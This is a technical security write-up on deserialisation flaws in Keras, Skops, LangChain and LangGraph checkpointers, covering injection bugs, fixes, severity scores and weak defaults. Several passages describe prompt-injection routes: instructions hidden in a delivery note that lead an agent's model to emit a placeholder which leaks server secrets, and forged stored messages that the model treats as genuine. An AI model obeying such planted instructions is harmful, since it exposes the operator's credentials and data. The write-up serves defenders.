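Skops requires the user to approve unfamiliar types before it loads them. But for one kind of entry, it checked a module name and a class name together, then ignored the module name and looked up the class name in a different module. A user could approve something that looked harmless while Skops called something else.

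Two of the six flaws involved older loading methods. Keras silently ignored safe mode for files in its older HDF5 format, and one Skops function switched to a pickle-based loader if a file was not a ZIP archive. In both cases, a developer who had chosen a supposedly safe loader could still have ended up with unrestricted loading, though these flaws provide little evidence about JSON itself.

The maintainers fixed all six flaws, but during the discussions Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code" and that Keras's safe mode was not reliable enough to be a security boundary.

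Many users already trusted Keras's safe mode because of its name. Digregorio and colleagues showed the same Keras code, with safe mode off and on, to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 44 were concerned about arbitrary code execution when safe mode was off, but only 8 when it was on. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, but the difference was large.

### LangChain's "lc" marker

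The LangChain code affected by CVE-2025-68664 also used JSON rather than pickle. Cyata (2025), which sells security software for AI agents, named the flaw LangGrinch. Its researcher reported the flaw to LangChain on 4 December 2025, and GCVE's copy of the GitHub advisory, *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), gives 23 December as the publication date.

LangChain's functions `dumps()` and `dumpd()` serialise its objects, and `load()` and `loads()` rebuild them. LangChain marks each saved object with the key `lc`, so a saved customer message looks roughly like this:

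```json
{
  "lc": 1,
  "type": "constructor",
  "id": ["langchain", "schema", "messages", "HumanMessage"],
  "kwargs": {"content": "Order 10482 arrived broken."}
}
```

The `id` names the class, and `kwargs` holds the values for the new object. When the loader finds this structure, it checks the class against an allowlist and then creates the object.

A message can also contain ordinary dictionaries, and an outsider may be able to put a key called `lc` in one of them. The serialiser should have escaped such a dictionary by wrapping it so that the loader would treat it as plain data. Instead, `dumps()` and `dumpd()` copied the dictionary unchanged, and the loader could not distinguish it from an object that LangChain had saved.

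The mistake was in the code that wrote the data, but its effect appeared in the code that read it. Cyata's researcher, who had been examining the loader, took some time to notice the missing step and says it had been absent for two and a half years. The maintainers' advisory, which OSV republished as *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), credits Porat with finding the mistake, and Tokarev and another researcher with findings that led to stricter defaults.

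### How the loader exposed secrets

LangChain also uses the marker for secrets. A saved connection to a model provider should not contain the actual key, so the saved data can hold a placeholder with the type `secret` and the name of an environment variable. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and many servers keep passwords and keys in them.

When `loads()` found a placeholder for a key left out of the saved data, it first looked for the name among any secrets the developer had supplied. If the name wasn't there, it searched the environment variables, because the option `secrets_from_env` was on by default. An attacker who got a false placeholder into the data could therefore choose which environment variable LangChain read and inserted during loading.

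The secret would then be in the server's memory, and Cyata describes two ways the attacker could get it out. The application might return the rebuilt data, for example as part of a conversation history that the model can repeat. Or the attacker could add a second false object, a client for Amazon's model service that sends a web request as soon as LangChain creates it. The attacker could choose where the request goes and have it include the secret, so they would not need to see the model's replies.

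### From a delivery note to a false object

LangChain keeps the metadata of a model's reply in free-form dictionaries, such as `response_metadata` and `additional_kwargs`, which holds extra values from the model's provider. According to OSV, these fields were the most common way to exploit the flaw, because prompt injection can influence their contents.

The false structure has to be a dictionary when LangChain serialises it. If the model writes curly brackets and the letters "lc" in its prose, the serialiser saves them as text and the loader returns the same text. The structure is dangerous when other code has already turned that part of the model's output into a dictionary, as a framework does with the arguments for a tool.

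In the shop, an attack could begin with instructions in a delivery note, which the model reads when the agent looks up the order. If the model follows them, it puts the false placeholder in a structured part of its reply. LangChain serialises the reply for a log or an event stream. When the application later loads that record, `loads()` replaces the placeholder with the secret. Loading only its own records would not have protected the shop, because its own server wrote this one.

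Cyata describes this route but does not report how often any model complied. On 24 December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded a proof of concept but no active exploitation, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68664* (2025).

### The twelve affected uses

The maintainers' advisory lists twelve ways an application could be vulnerable. This section groups them by where the hostile data would come from.

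| Source of the data | Affected features |
| --- | --- |
| Live replies and conversations | `astream_events(version="v1")`; `Runnable.astream_log()`; `RunnableWithMessageHistory` |
| Data the application serialises or loads itself | `dumps()` or `dumpd()` followed by `load()` or `loads()`; `load()` or `loads()` alone |
| Stored documents and cached replies | `InMemoryVectorStore.load()`; caches from `langchain-community`; `create_lc_store` or `create_kv_docstore`; `MultiVectorRetriever` with a byte store |
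| Shared prompts and recorded runs | `hub.pull`; `StringRunEvaluatorChain`; `LangSmithRunChatLoader` |

The advisory lists nine of the twelve features as vulnerable only when they handle untrusted data. It sets no such condition for the other three, which handle live replies and conversations, where untrusted text is normal. Prompt injection could also reach these three most directly. Version 2 of `astream_events` is not vulnerable.

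An attacker who wanted to steal a secret through this flaw needed all of the following:

- **A vulnerable version.** The application used langchain-core before 0.3.81, or a 1.x version before 1.2.5.
- **Influence over a dictionary.** The attacker could place the marker and the accompanying fields in data that LangChain serialised or loaded.
- **A later load.** Some part of the application or framework passed the data to LangChain's loader.
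- **A secret within reach.** The environment search was on, and the attacker knew or could guess the variable's name. Many applications use standard names such as `OPENAI_API_KEY`.
- **A way out.** The application returned the rebuilt data, or the server could send a request to an address of the attacker's choice.

Teams should check the version against more than one database. As of July 2026, the OSV record listed only versions below 0.3.81 as affected, so a tool relying only on that record would have missed a vulnerable installation of 1.2.0. NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, also lists the range that includes 1.2.0.

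### Why this is not arbitrary code execution

LangGrinch let an attacker make LangChain treat data as an object, but only an object from a class that LangChain trusted. The server ran LangChain's code with the attacker's values, which gave the attacker less control than running their own code would. By comparison, the first Keras flaw let a file specify functions from outside the library, and an unrestricted pickle can specify anything Python can import.

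Cyata found that most of the permitted classes did nothing harmful when LangChain created them. The sources disagree on which packages LangChain trusted. The advisory names `langchain_core`, `langchain` and `langchain_community`, while Cyata's list also includes packages for particular providers. One of these, `langchain_aws`, contains the client that sends a request when it is created, so an attack using that client would not have worked on a server without the package.

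Cyata found a possible route to code execution through Jinja2, a language for text templates. The loader could create a prompt template in this format, and filling one in can run Python code. But `loads()` only created the template, so an attack would work only if the application later filled it in. Cyata suspected that an attacker might be able to run code through `loads()` alone, but had not found a way.

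The same confusion between data and objects has appeared elsewhere in LangChain. NVD's *CVE-2025-68665* describes a failure to escape the `lc` key in the JavaScript version, and GitLab lists a later bypass of the escaping in the Python version.

### Why the scores differ

GitHub gave LangGrinch a score of 9.3 (critical), while NIST, the US standards institute that runs NVD, gave it 8.2 (high). GCVE shows both sets of ratings. GitHub and NIST agree that an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over a network, without an account or another person's help. Both rate its impact as high for confidentiality, low for integrity (unauthorised changes) and none for availability.

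GitHub and NIST disagree only about scope, which GitHub rated "changed" and NIST rated "unchanged". According to *Scope*, a definition from the software-security centre CERT/CC, scope is unchanged if the flaw affects only resources under the same authority as the vulnerable component, and changed if it affects resources beyond the privileges intended for that component.

Neither record includes a reason for its rating, but both ratings are defensible. LangChain runs in the same process as the application and can already read its environment variables, which supports NIST's rating. The other rating is defensible because a stolen key may give access to an account with a model provider or cloud service that LangChain does not control.

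The difference in scope changes the CVSS score by 1.1 points. With unchanged scope, the formula adds 4.22 for impact to 3.89 for ease of exploitation, and rounds the total of just over 8.1 up to 8.2. With changed scope, the impact rises to 4.72 and the total is multiplied by 1.08, which gives 9.3.

Neither score is based on arbitrary code execution, which would normally be rated as having a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. With those ratings, NIST's score would have been 9.8. Under the *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, which maintains the system, a base score reflects the reasonable worst case across different installations, so both scores overstate the risk to a server with no secrets in its environment.

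## Stored agent state as an entry point

Anyone who can influence what LangGraph's checkpoint database returns can influence what the model reads next. In some versions from 2025 and early 2026, they could also run code in the agent's process.

### What a checkpoint contains

The SQLite checkpointer stores each checkpoint as one row in a table with seven columns, which Porat lists. For the shop's refund agent, a row might look like this:

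| Column | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `thread_id` | The conversation | `refund-10482` |
| `checkpoint_ns` | The part of the graph that the state belongs to | Empty, for the main graph |
| `checkpoint_id` | This checkpoint's identifier | A code that sorts by age |
| `parent_checkpoint_id` | The previous checkpoint | The code from the step before |
| `type` | The format of the saved state | `msgpack` |
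| `checkpoint` | The saved state, as bytes | The messages, the order record and the proposed refund |
| `metadata` | A description of the step, as JSON | `{"source": "loop", "step": 2}` |

LangGraph uses the `type` column to choose a deserialiser, so an attacker who controls a whole row can choose the format as well as the bytes. The metadata is readable JSON, so an application can search it, for example to find all of one user's checkpoints.

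A second table holds the outputs of individual nodes. If several nodes run in parallel and one fails, LangGraph can reuse the saved outputs of the others instead of rerunning them. These outputs go through the same serialiser as the checkpoints, so the table needs the same protection.

### When LangGraph writes and reads checkpoints

A developer can set LangGraph to write each checkpoint before the next step starts, write it while the next step runs, or write only when the run ends. According to LangChain, a pause for human approval also counts as an end. The shop's refund request is therefore in the database overnight under all three settings.

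LangGraph can resume a conversation from the latest checkpoint or replay it from an older one, repeating every later step, including the calls to the model. An application can also request a thread's whole history with `get_state_history()`, which calls the checkpointer's `list()` method to fetch the matching rows and deserialise each one. A page that shows customers the text of their past conversations may therefore rebuild hundreds of objects.

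A checkpoint outlasts the web request that created it and remains until someone deletes it. An attacker can therefore plant data on Monday that does nothing until a member of staff opens the conversation on Friday. LangChain's *Persistence* warns that checkpoints accumulate over long conversations and suggests a scheduled job to remove old ones. Because checkpoints are kept so long, LangGraph must still read formats it no longer writes, or old conversations would stop working.

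### Reading state, planting false content and running code

The simplest harm is that an attacker reads other people's state. Encrypting checkpoints protects them if someone steals the database file, but not if someone exploits a flawed search page, because LangGraph decrypts each checkpoint before passing it to the application.

An attacker can also plant false content. Suppose someone edits the shop's saved state to include a message in which a staff member agrees to a £400 refund. The message is ordinary text, so even a strict deserialiser would accept it, and the model would read it as part of the conversation. LangGraph would then copy it into each later checkpoint.

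An attacker could alter an agent's stored state with LangGraph's own editing function, `update_state`, if a support tool exposed it to the wrong people. The caller can specify which node an edit appears to come from, which affects which node runs next. In a badly designed refund agent, an edit could make it look as though the approval step had already run. LangGraph labels these edits `update` in the metadata, so a defender can search for them, but someone who writes to the database directly can use any label.

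Removing the false message is harder than adding it. An edit creates a new checkpoint and leaves the old ones unchanged, so replaying an earlier checkpoint that contains the message would bring it back. False content in a LangGraph store, which keeps information such as customer preferences across conversations, could affect threads that the attacker never touched.

The worst harm occurs when an attacker plants data that runs code on the server when LangGraph loads it. The attacker can then also read and falsify the stored state. Check Point, which employs Porat and sells security products for AI agents, warns that an attacker could also move from the server into the internal network.

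### A search result that nobody had stored

The attack that Porat published in June 2026 starts with a search of the checkpoint metadata. The application supplies a filter made up of field names, called keys, and the values to look for:

```python
filter = {"source": "input"}
```

The SQLite checkpointer turned this into a database condition, slightly simplified here:

```sql
WHERE json_extract(metadata, '$.source') = ?
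```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database receives the value `input` separately from the text of the query, so it treats the value as data whatever punctuation it contains. Programmers call this binding a value, and it is the standard defence against SQL injection.

LangGraph did not protect the key this way. It pasted `source` directly into the query text, so a quotation mark in the key could end the field name early, and the database would parse the rest of the key as SQL. This flaw is CVE-2025-67644. The developers probably thought of field names as written by programmers and values as typed by users.

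The easiest way to exploit the flaw is to add a condition that is always true, which makes the search return every checkpoint in the table. The GitHub Advisory Database entry *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025) gives an example. An application that relied on the filter to separate its users would have shown one user everyone else's conversations.

Porat found a more serious use. SQL can append the results of a second query to those of the first, and the second query doesn't have to read from a table. For example, this harmless query returns a row containing the word "hello", even if the database is empty:

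```sql
SELECT 'hello'
```

An attacker could use the key to append a row with the same seven columns as a checkpoint. The database would then return the genuine checkpoints along with one whose contents came entirely from the attacker's request.

The false row existed only in the results of that one query, so the attacker did not have to write anything to the database. An investigator who examined the checkpoint table afterwards would have found nothing wrong, and tighter write controls on the table would not have prevented the attack.

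### How the false row ran code

The `list()` method passed the false row to the deserialiser along with the genuine ones. The row could specify its own format. LangGraph rejected pickle by default, and Porat judged that JSON would not lead to code execution, which left MessagePack.

One of LangGraph's MessagePack handlers called any function named in the saved bytes, including the Python function that runs system commands. Combined with the SQL injection, this flaw (CVE-2026-28277) let an attacker run code on the server with a single web request.

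LangGraph made the function call while preparing the history, before the application received anything it could check. If the call failed, the handler suppressed the error and LangGraph continued with an empty value instead of the result, so an attacker's unsuccessful attempts might not have appeared in the application's error log.

Porat may have been too confident about JSON. The Python Packaging Authority's July 2026 record, *LangGraph Checkpoint*, describes another flaw in the same serialiser that could let JSON checkpoints run code. LangGraph had stopped writing checkpoints that needed the flawed feature when it moved to MessagePack, but it could still load them. GitLab lists the flaw as CVE-2026-48775, and version 4.1.1 of langgraph-checkpoint fixes it.

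### Which servers were at risk

Porat's attack worked only if all of these were true:

- The team hosted LangGraph itself and used the SQLite checkpointer in a version before 3.0.1.
- The application gave users access to the history function, for example through a search page.
- Users could choose the keys in the filter. A page with a fixed menu of fields and a free-text box for the value would not have been vulnerable.
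- LangGraph's deserialiser still accepted any function named in a MessagePack checkpoint.

LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, was not affected. It uses PostgreSQL, and the maintainers say its customers could not substitute their own checkpointer.

Porat did find a lesser problem in the PostgreSQL checkpointer, which the SQLite checkpointer shared. Both inserted some numbers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into their queries. Python does not enforce declared types, so an application could have passed text where LangGraph expected a number. The maintainers fixed this but did not classify the SQLite result limit as a vulnerability, because an application would have had to ignore the declared type. The distinction is reasonable, since a hostile filter key is still text, which is the type the function accepts.

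Nobody has published a count of vulnerable servers. LangGraph's download count is little help in estimating the number, because the SQLite checkpointer is a separate package. LangChain recommends it for experiments and local work, so most large production systems were probably not at risk. Small internal tools are more likely to have kept SQLite, and according to Check Point, self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication. If a team had put such a tool on an open network without adding a login, anyone who found it could have sent the request.

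Porat reported both flaws to LangChain on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQL injection on 10 December, which blocked the attack, and released its fix for the MessagePack flaw on 5 March 2026. Porat waited until 11 June to publish the details. However, he says other researchers found both flaws independently in November and December, so a capable attacker could have found them before the first fix.

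### Searches that exposed other users' conversations

Porat reported a similar injection, CVE-2026-27022, in a checkpointer for Redis, a database that many web applications use for fast temporary storage. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026), the checkpointer inserted both keys and values directly into queries in Redis's own search language. Limiting users to a fixed list of fields would therefore not have been enough to protect an application.

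An attacker could use a value to add an "or" condition to the search, so that a request for the checkpoints in one customer's thread would also match those in any other thread. The advisory rates the impact on confidentiality as high and the impact on integrity as none.

Check Point says the code-execution attack works with "the SQLite or Redis checkpointer", but the advisory does not support this for Redis. It describes a way to read other threads but no way to add a false row, and the affected package is written in JavaScript. The MessagePack handler that called functions is written in Python, so the two flaws are in different programs.

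Two flaws in checkpointers for MongoDB, another database, had much the same effect. A MongoDB query can contain operators such as "not equal to", written as small JSON objects. GCVE's *Langgraphjs* describes how the JavaScript checkpointer accepted such an object in place of a thread identifier, so a request for "any thread not equal to X" could return another customer's checkpoint. LangChain fixed this in version 1.3.1. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Store-Mongodb package* (2026) reports that the Python package accepted operators in its search filter. CraftedSignal's *NoSQL Operator Injection in LangGraph MongoDB Libraries* (2026) lists that flaw as CVE-2026-55253 and says an attacker would need an account.

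Other frameworks have had the same flaw. Spring AI, a Java framework, let users inject search terms into its Redis chat memory and match every conversation in the index. Spring's *RediSearch Tag Injection in RedisChatMemoryRepository Allows Cross-Conversation Data Exposure* (2026) notes that three other functions in the same class already escaped their input. Each database has its own query language, so developers have to rewrite the protection for each one and can easily miss a function.

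### Hostile data that the application saved itself

An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-64439, let attackers run code without an injection or any access to the database. LangGraph normally saved state as MessagePack, but it switched to JSON when the state contained certain invalid Unicode characters, which MessagePack cannot store. The JSON loader recognised an `lc` marker similar to LangChain's but restricted it far less, so marked data could name almost any Python function and LangGraph would call it.

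An attacker had to get two things into the agent's state: a dictionary with the right marker and fields, and an invalid character to trigger the switch to JSON. The GitHub Advisory Database's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025) demonstrates the attack with a dictionary from the user's input and a character from a node that has fetched text. LangGraph saves both in a checkpoint during the first run. A second run on the same thread loads the checkpoint and calls the function.

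As with LangGrinch, ordinary typed text was harmless. Applications were at risk if they accepted structured data from users or turned a model's output into dictionaries. The maintainers published the advisory on 5 November 2025. The fixed version restricts the loader to an allowlist and no longer falls back to JSON.

LangGraph's cache saves a node's result for reuse when the same input comes up again. The checkpointer did not allow pickle by default, but the cache allowed it for objects that MessagePack could not handle, so an attacker who could write to the cache could plant a pickle that ran code. OSV lists this flaw as GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9. Caching is off by default, according to the OSV record. A developer had to set up a cache and enable it for particular nodes.

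### Package names and fixed versions

The published accounts disagree about which packages contain some of these flaws and which versions fix them. The advisories and package records support the following:

| Flaw | Package | First fixed version | Date of fix or advisory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-64439 (JSON fallback) | langgraph-checkpoint, Python | 3.0.0 | 5 November 2025 |
| CVE-2025-67644 (SQLite injection) | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite, Python | 3.0.1 | 10 December 2025 |
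| CVE-2026-27022 (Redis injection) | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis, JavaScript | 1.0.2 | 18–20 February 2026 |
| GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9 (pickle in the cache) | langgraph-checkpoint, Python | 4.0.0 | 25 February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-28277 (MessagePack) | langgraph and langgraph-checkpoint, Python | 1.0.10 and 4.0.1 | 5 March 2026 |

For the Redis flaw, Porat and Check Point tell users to install langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2. That is a Python package, which had only reached version 0.4.0 in March, according to PyPI's *recent updates for langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026). The advisory refers to the JavaScript package, whose name begins with `@langchain/`. The Hacker News names the correct package but gives the fixed version as 1.0.1, which the advisory contradicts.

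Sources disagree about which package the MessagePack flaw affects and whether it has been fixed. The maintainers' advisory lists the affected package as langgraph and the fixed version as 1.0.10. Porat also gives that version, but his timeline attributes the fix to langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1 and misprints the CVE number as CVE-2026-28227. According to the CVE record, which OSV republishes, the product is the SQLite checkpointer "in version 1.0.9 and prior" and no patch is public.

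The CVE record is wrong about both the product and the patch. The SQLite package went straight from version 1.0.4 to 2.0.0, and version 1.0.9 was a release of langgraph. The other two accounts are compatible, because langgraph installs langgraph-checkpoint, which contains the deserialiser. A team should check that it has at least the fixed version of each. Even then, LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), released in November, still lets MessagePack call any Python type unless the developer turns on strict mode.

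### Does an attacker need write access to the store?

LangChain's maintainers call the MessagePack flaw a "post-exploitation" issue, meaning that it is useful only to an attacker who has already broken in. Their argument, in the GitHub Advisory Database's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), has four premises:

1. An attacker must be able to change the checkpoint bytes in the database.
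2. In most deployments, an attacker with that access has already caused a serious incident.
3. The flaw makes the incident worse by turning write access to the database into code execution in the agent's process.
4. There is no evidence of attacks, and the maintainers know of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments.

The claim about write access is true when LangGraph saves data in its usual format, MessagePack. MessagePack stores dictionaries and extension types differently, so it can't turn a customer's dictionary into a function call, whereas the JSON fallback could. But Porat's SQL injection needed no write access. An attacker has to control the bytes that the checkpointer reads, and can do that without changing the database.

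The maintainers published this argument in March 2026, 12 weeks after they fixed the SQL injection. Their claim to know of no practical attack was therefore defensible for updated servers, but Porat's attack still worked on a server that met his conditions and had an older SQLite package. The maintainers had received his reports of both flaws on the same day in November. PyPA's July record for the later JSON flaw repeats the claim about write access, although Porat had already published a way around it.

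The maintainers had also played down the SQL injection, arguing that users who can choose filter keys "likely already have legitimate access to query the checkpoint database" and so might gain no new privileges. This may be true of an internal tool for developers, but the advisory's example is a web page that takes the key from a user's request. A customer who is allowed to search old conversations is not also allowed to read other customers' conversations or run code on the server.

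Whether write access already amounts to a serious incident depends on who shares the database. If only the agent's account can write checkpoints, an outsider who writes one must have stolen a password or broken into something important. But suppose the shop's newsletter program uses the same database server, with a legitimate account that can write to every table. A minor flaw in that program could then let an attacker plant a checkpoint and take over the refund agent and its keys.

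The maintainers' advisory on the cache lists ways an attacker might gain write access, including a cache shared with other customers or services, a Redis server with weak authentication, and a SQLite file on a shared disk. Checkpoints can be exposed in the same ways. An agent might also provide the access itself if it has a tool that runs database commands under the checkpointer's account. A hostile message could then cause the model to change the checkpoint table.

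Porat and the maintainers agree that the flaw lets an attacker who controls a checkpoint execute code. How much more the attacker gains depends on what the agent's process can access. The maintainers mention environment variables and cloud credentials as possible gains.

No attacks are known, and Porat reports none. This is some reassurance, but it would be stronger evidence if attacks left clear traces. Porat's method stored no false row, and LangGraph suppressed errors from failed function calls, so a team could have missed an attack unless it kept detailed records of web requests or of the programs its server started.

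The dispute also affects the severity score. GitHub's 6.8 is based on an attacker who is on a nearby network and already has high privileges. If the attacker can instead reach the server over the internet with an ordinary user account, and every other rating stays the same, the CVSS formula gives 8.8.

The maintainers' description fits a server where only the agent can write checkpoints and outsiders can't alter the results of its queries. A team can check write access by listing the database accounts and their permissions. The queries are harder to be sure about, since researchers found injection flaws in LangGraph's SQLite, Redis and MongoDB packages within a year. A team that hosts its own checkpoint database should therefore restrict what LangGraph can rebuild from it, even if no other service has write access.

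## Making deserialisation safer, and what the fixes leave open

A team can make deserialisation safer by changing what it stores, what the loader will build, who can produce valid data, or what the loading process can access. The table ranks five defences by how well they stop stored data from running code. The ranking is different in the last column, which covers a forged message in which a staff member approves a £400 refund.

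| Defence | Forged row that names a harmful function | Hostile dictionary that the application saved itself | Forged refund approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store plain data and rebuild objects in the application's own code | Stops it, if the loader accepts nothing else | Stops it, on the same condition | No effect |
| Permit only listed classes | Stops it, unless a listed class is harmful | Stops it, unless a listed class is harmful | No effect |
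| Authenticate the stored bytes with a key | Stops it, if the attacker lacks the key | No effect | Stops it, if the attacker lacks the key |
| Encrypt the stored bytes | Unreliable without authentication | No effect | Unreliable without authentication |
| Decode in a process with few rights | The function runs but can reach little | The function runs but can reach little | No effect |

**Plain data.** The shop could save an order as two numbers and have its own code check them and create the `Order` object. But this does not restrict what the loader accepts. If LangGraph still accepts MessagePack's extension types, an attacker can still store a row that names a function. The stored numbers can also be false, so the shop could save only the order number and fetch the total from the order database when it needs it.

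An allowlist of permitted classes lets a program keep loading its custom objects, but someone has to maintain the list. Each entry should name a single class, because whole modules tend to contain something an attacker can misuse, as Keras's modules did. An allowlist restricts which types the loader builds but doesn't verify that the data in them is true.

With **authentication**, the program uses a secret key to compute a short code from the bytes and stores the code beside them. Before loading a row, it computes the code again and refuses the row if the two differ. This would have stopped Porat's false row, because he could make the database return any bytes but had no key. The code should also cover the format label and the thread identifier, or someone with write access could copy a genuine approval from one thread into another. Even then, an attacker could put back an older genuine row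 from the same thread.

An authentication code shows only that the application wrote the bytes. In the JSON fallback flaw of 2025, the application itself saved the customer's malicious dictionary, so it would have computed a valid code for that data.

Encrypting serialised data hides its contents but does not always reveal changes to it. In some modes of AES, the standard cipher, flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data. An attacker who knows an amount and where it is stored can therefore change it without the key. Other modes add an authentication code, so decryption fails if anything has changed. LangChain's *EncryptedSerializer* describes its ready-made option only as AES encryption, so a team should check which mode its version uses.

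The team should also check whether the checkpoint loader accepts unencrypted rows. OpenZeppelin's *repository encryption*, which comes from outside the agent field, shows a loader that accepts both encrypted records and plain text saved before encryption was introduced. If a checkpoint loader did the same, an attacker could bypass the encryption by writing a plain row. The team can test for this by putting a harmless unencrypted row in a test database and trying to load it.

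A separate process with few rights and no keys can decode the checkpoint and return plain data to the agent. An attacker who takes over that process still decides what the agent receives, and if the process returned pickled objects, the agent would face the original deserialisation risk again. LangChain intends its serialiser to run inside LangGraph's execution loop, so this separation would need custom code. Most teams will find it easier to limit the rights of the whole agent process.

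### LangChain's fix of December 2025

LangChain responded to LangGrinch, the flaw that turned an outsider's dictionary into an object, with the four changes that OSV lists. The first repairs the escaping. `dumps()` and `dumpd()` now wrap an ordinary dictionary that contains the key `lc`, roughly like this:

```json
{"escaped": {"lc": 1, "note": "typed by a customer"}}
```

The loader removes the wrapper and returns the dictionary as data. The wrapper protects only data serialised by a patched version of LangChain. Records from older versions have no wrapper, and an attacker who can write directly to a file that `load()` reads can omit the wrapper.

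The other three changes limit the damage in those cases:

- **A narrower list.** The option `allowed_objects` now defaults to `"core"`, a fixed set of LangChain classes. Before, the loader accepted any serialisable class from LangChain's trusted packages.
- **No automatic secrets.** `secrets_from_env` is off by default, so a false placeholder can no longer pull a key out of the server's environment variables.
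- **No Jinja2 templates.** A check called `init_validator` blocks them by default, because filling in a Jinja2 template can run Python code.

A developer can undo each of these fixes with one argument. Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* reproduces the migration advice, which includes `secrets_from_env=True` and `init_validator=None`, along with a warning to disable the Jinja2 check only for trusted data. Teams that hit an error after upgrading may well have pasted in one of these arguments, so a reviewer should search the code for both, and for `allowed_objects="all"`.

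### CVE-2026-44843: callers that still allowed every object

In May 2026 LangChain's maintainers disclosed that three older features in its own code called `load()` with `allowed_objects="all"`, which permits every class on LangChain's full list. GCVE's *GHSA-PJWX-R37V-7724* (2026) names them as `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, `astream_log()` and version 1 of `astream_events()`. The December advisory had listed the same three as vulnerable without any condition about untrusted data.

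Suppose the shop's website sends each customer message to the agent as JSON. One customer replaces the expected text with a dictionary describing an `AIMessage`, LangChain's class for a model's reply. If the shop passes the dictionary on unchanged, `RunnableWithMessageHistory` may turn it into a message object and store it in the conversation. The customer's words, perhaps a promise of a refund, would then reach the model as its own earlier reply. An attacker might also obtain a key or make the server send a request, but only by finding a permitted class that reads credentials or opens a connection when LangChain creates an instance of it.

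An application was exposed only if it accepted structured input, did not reduce that input to a fixed form, passed its nested dictionaries to LangChain, and used an affected feature. Converting every customer message to a plain string would probably have prevented the attack. In its 27 May assessment, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-44843*, CISA recorded no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate it.

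Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 of langchain-core contain the fix. LangChain is also deprecating the three features and plans to require callers of `load()` to specify which objects they expect.

This was mainly a gap in coverage, because LangChain had introduced a narrow default but three of its own callers overrode it. The forged reply also shows a limit of allowlists. A conversation history has to contain `AIMessage` objects, so even a very short list would permit them. The rule that a customer should never supply one has to come from the application.

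The same release fixed a second weakness, reported by Porat, in which a faulty check for LangChain's secret placeholders let a malicious dictionary bypass the escaping. The problem lies in the format's design, which stores LangChain's own markers and outsiders' data in the same kind of dictionary, so an attacker can try to imitate any exception to the escaping rule.

### LangGraph's allowlist is optional

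LangGraph added an allowlist for MessagePack checkpoints in March 2026. GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, gives three settings for the option `allowed_msgpack_modules`:

| Setting | What LangGraph rebuilds |
| --- | --- |
| `True`, the default | Any type, with a logged warning if the type is not registered |
| `None` | Only a built-in set of safe types |
| A list of classes | The safe types and exactly the classes listed |

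Setting the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK=true` changes the default from `True` to `None`. Here `None` is the strictest option, although Python programmers often use it to mean "no preference".

The safe types include dates, decimal numbers, sets, network addresses, file paths and compiled regular expressions. Building any of these does little by itself, but the application must still handle the result carefully. For example, a forged file path becomes dangerous when the program opens the file.

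Upgrading does not turn on the restriction. With default settings, a server running the fixed version logs a warning, which may help an investigator, but still rebuilds the object and so does not stop an attack. LangChain tells new applications to use strict mode or supply a list, but the default was still permissive in version 4.3.2 of langgraph-checkpoint, released on 14 November 2026. The release notes from 3 to 20 November in Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the default.

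LangChain apparently intends to block unregistered types, because the warning it logs includes the sentence "This will be blocked in a future version." For now, the permissive default avoids breaking saved conversations. Other frameworks have made the same choice. Apache Burr's *Serialization & Deserialization* describes a loader for one common kind of object. The loader takes the module name from the stored data, and without an allowlist it issues a security warning and proceeds.

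Developers may also miss strict mode, because the serialiser section of LangChain's guide to checkpointers explains how to enable pickle and encryption but does not cover it.

### When strict mode does not take effect

Strict mode depends on the checkpointer. When a developer compiles a graph with the environment variable on, LangGraph works out which classes the graph's state uses and passes the list to the checkpointer's `with_allowlist` method. According to the advisory, if a checkpointer lacks this method, LangGraph may skip enforcement and only log a warning. A custom function for unpacking MessagePack can also bypass the list.

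A checkpointer can also prevent developers from configuring the serialiser. MongoDB's *[LangGraph] Upgrade API used for serialization to allow input of allowed_json_modules* records that the company's checkpointer gave callers no way to pass the corresponding list for JSON. MongoDB has since marked the work as done.

Configuration mistakes can leave the restriction off without any error. In *How to register type in langgraph*, the forum user sog tried to register a class through the environment variable `LANGCHAIN_ALLOWED_MSGPACK_MODULES`. According to the reply, no such variable exists. LangGraph reads only `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK`, which can be on or off but cannot hold class names, and it reads the variable once, during import. Setting it after the import has no effect, so the deployment's settings are a safer place for it.

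LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules* also documents how to set the list in a project's configuration file, `langgraph.json`. But in *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*, a developer on UiPath's LangChain integration reported that the development server ignored this setting and started normally even when the value was obviously invalid. A team could therefore have `null`, the strict setting, in that file and still be running the permissive default.

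### PYSEC-2026-2573: the older JSON format

`LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` applies to MessagePack, but LangGraph can also read checkpoints in JSON, which has its own list. An attacker who controls a whole row can choose the format.

LangGraph first restricted the JSON loader in version 3.0 of langgraph-checkpoint, fixing the flaw its maintainers disclosed in November 2025. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) describes a remaining way to run code, which affected every version before 4.1.1. That record dates from 13 July, but OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) shows the flaw had been public since 16 June.

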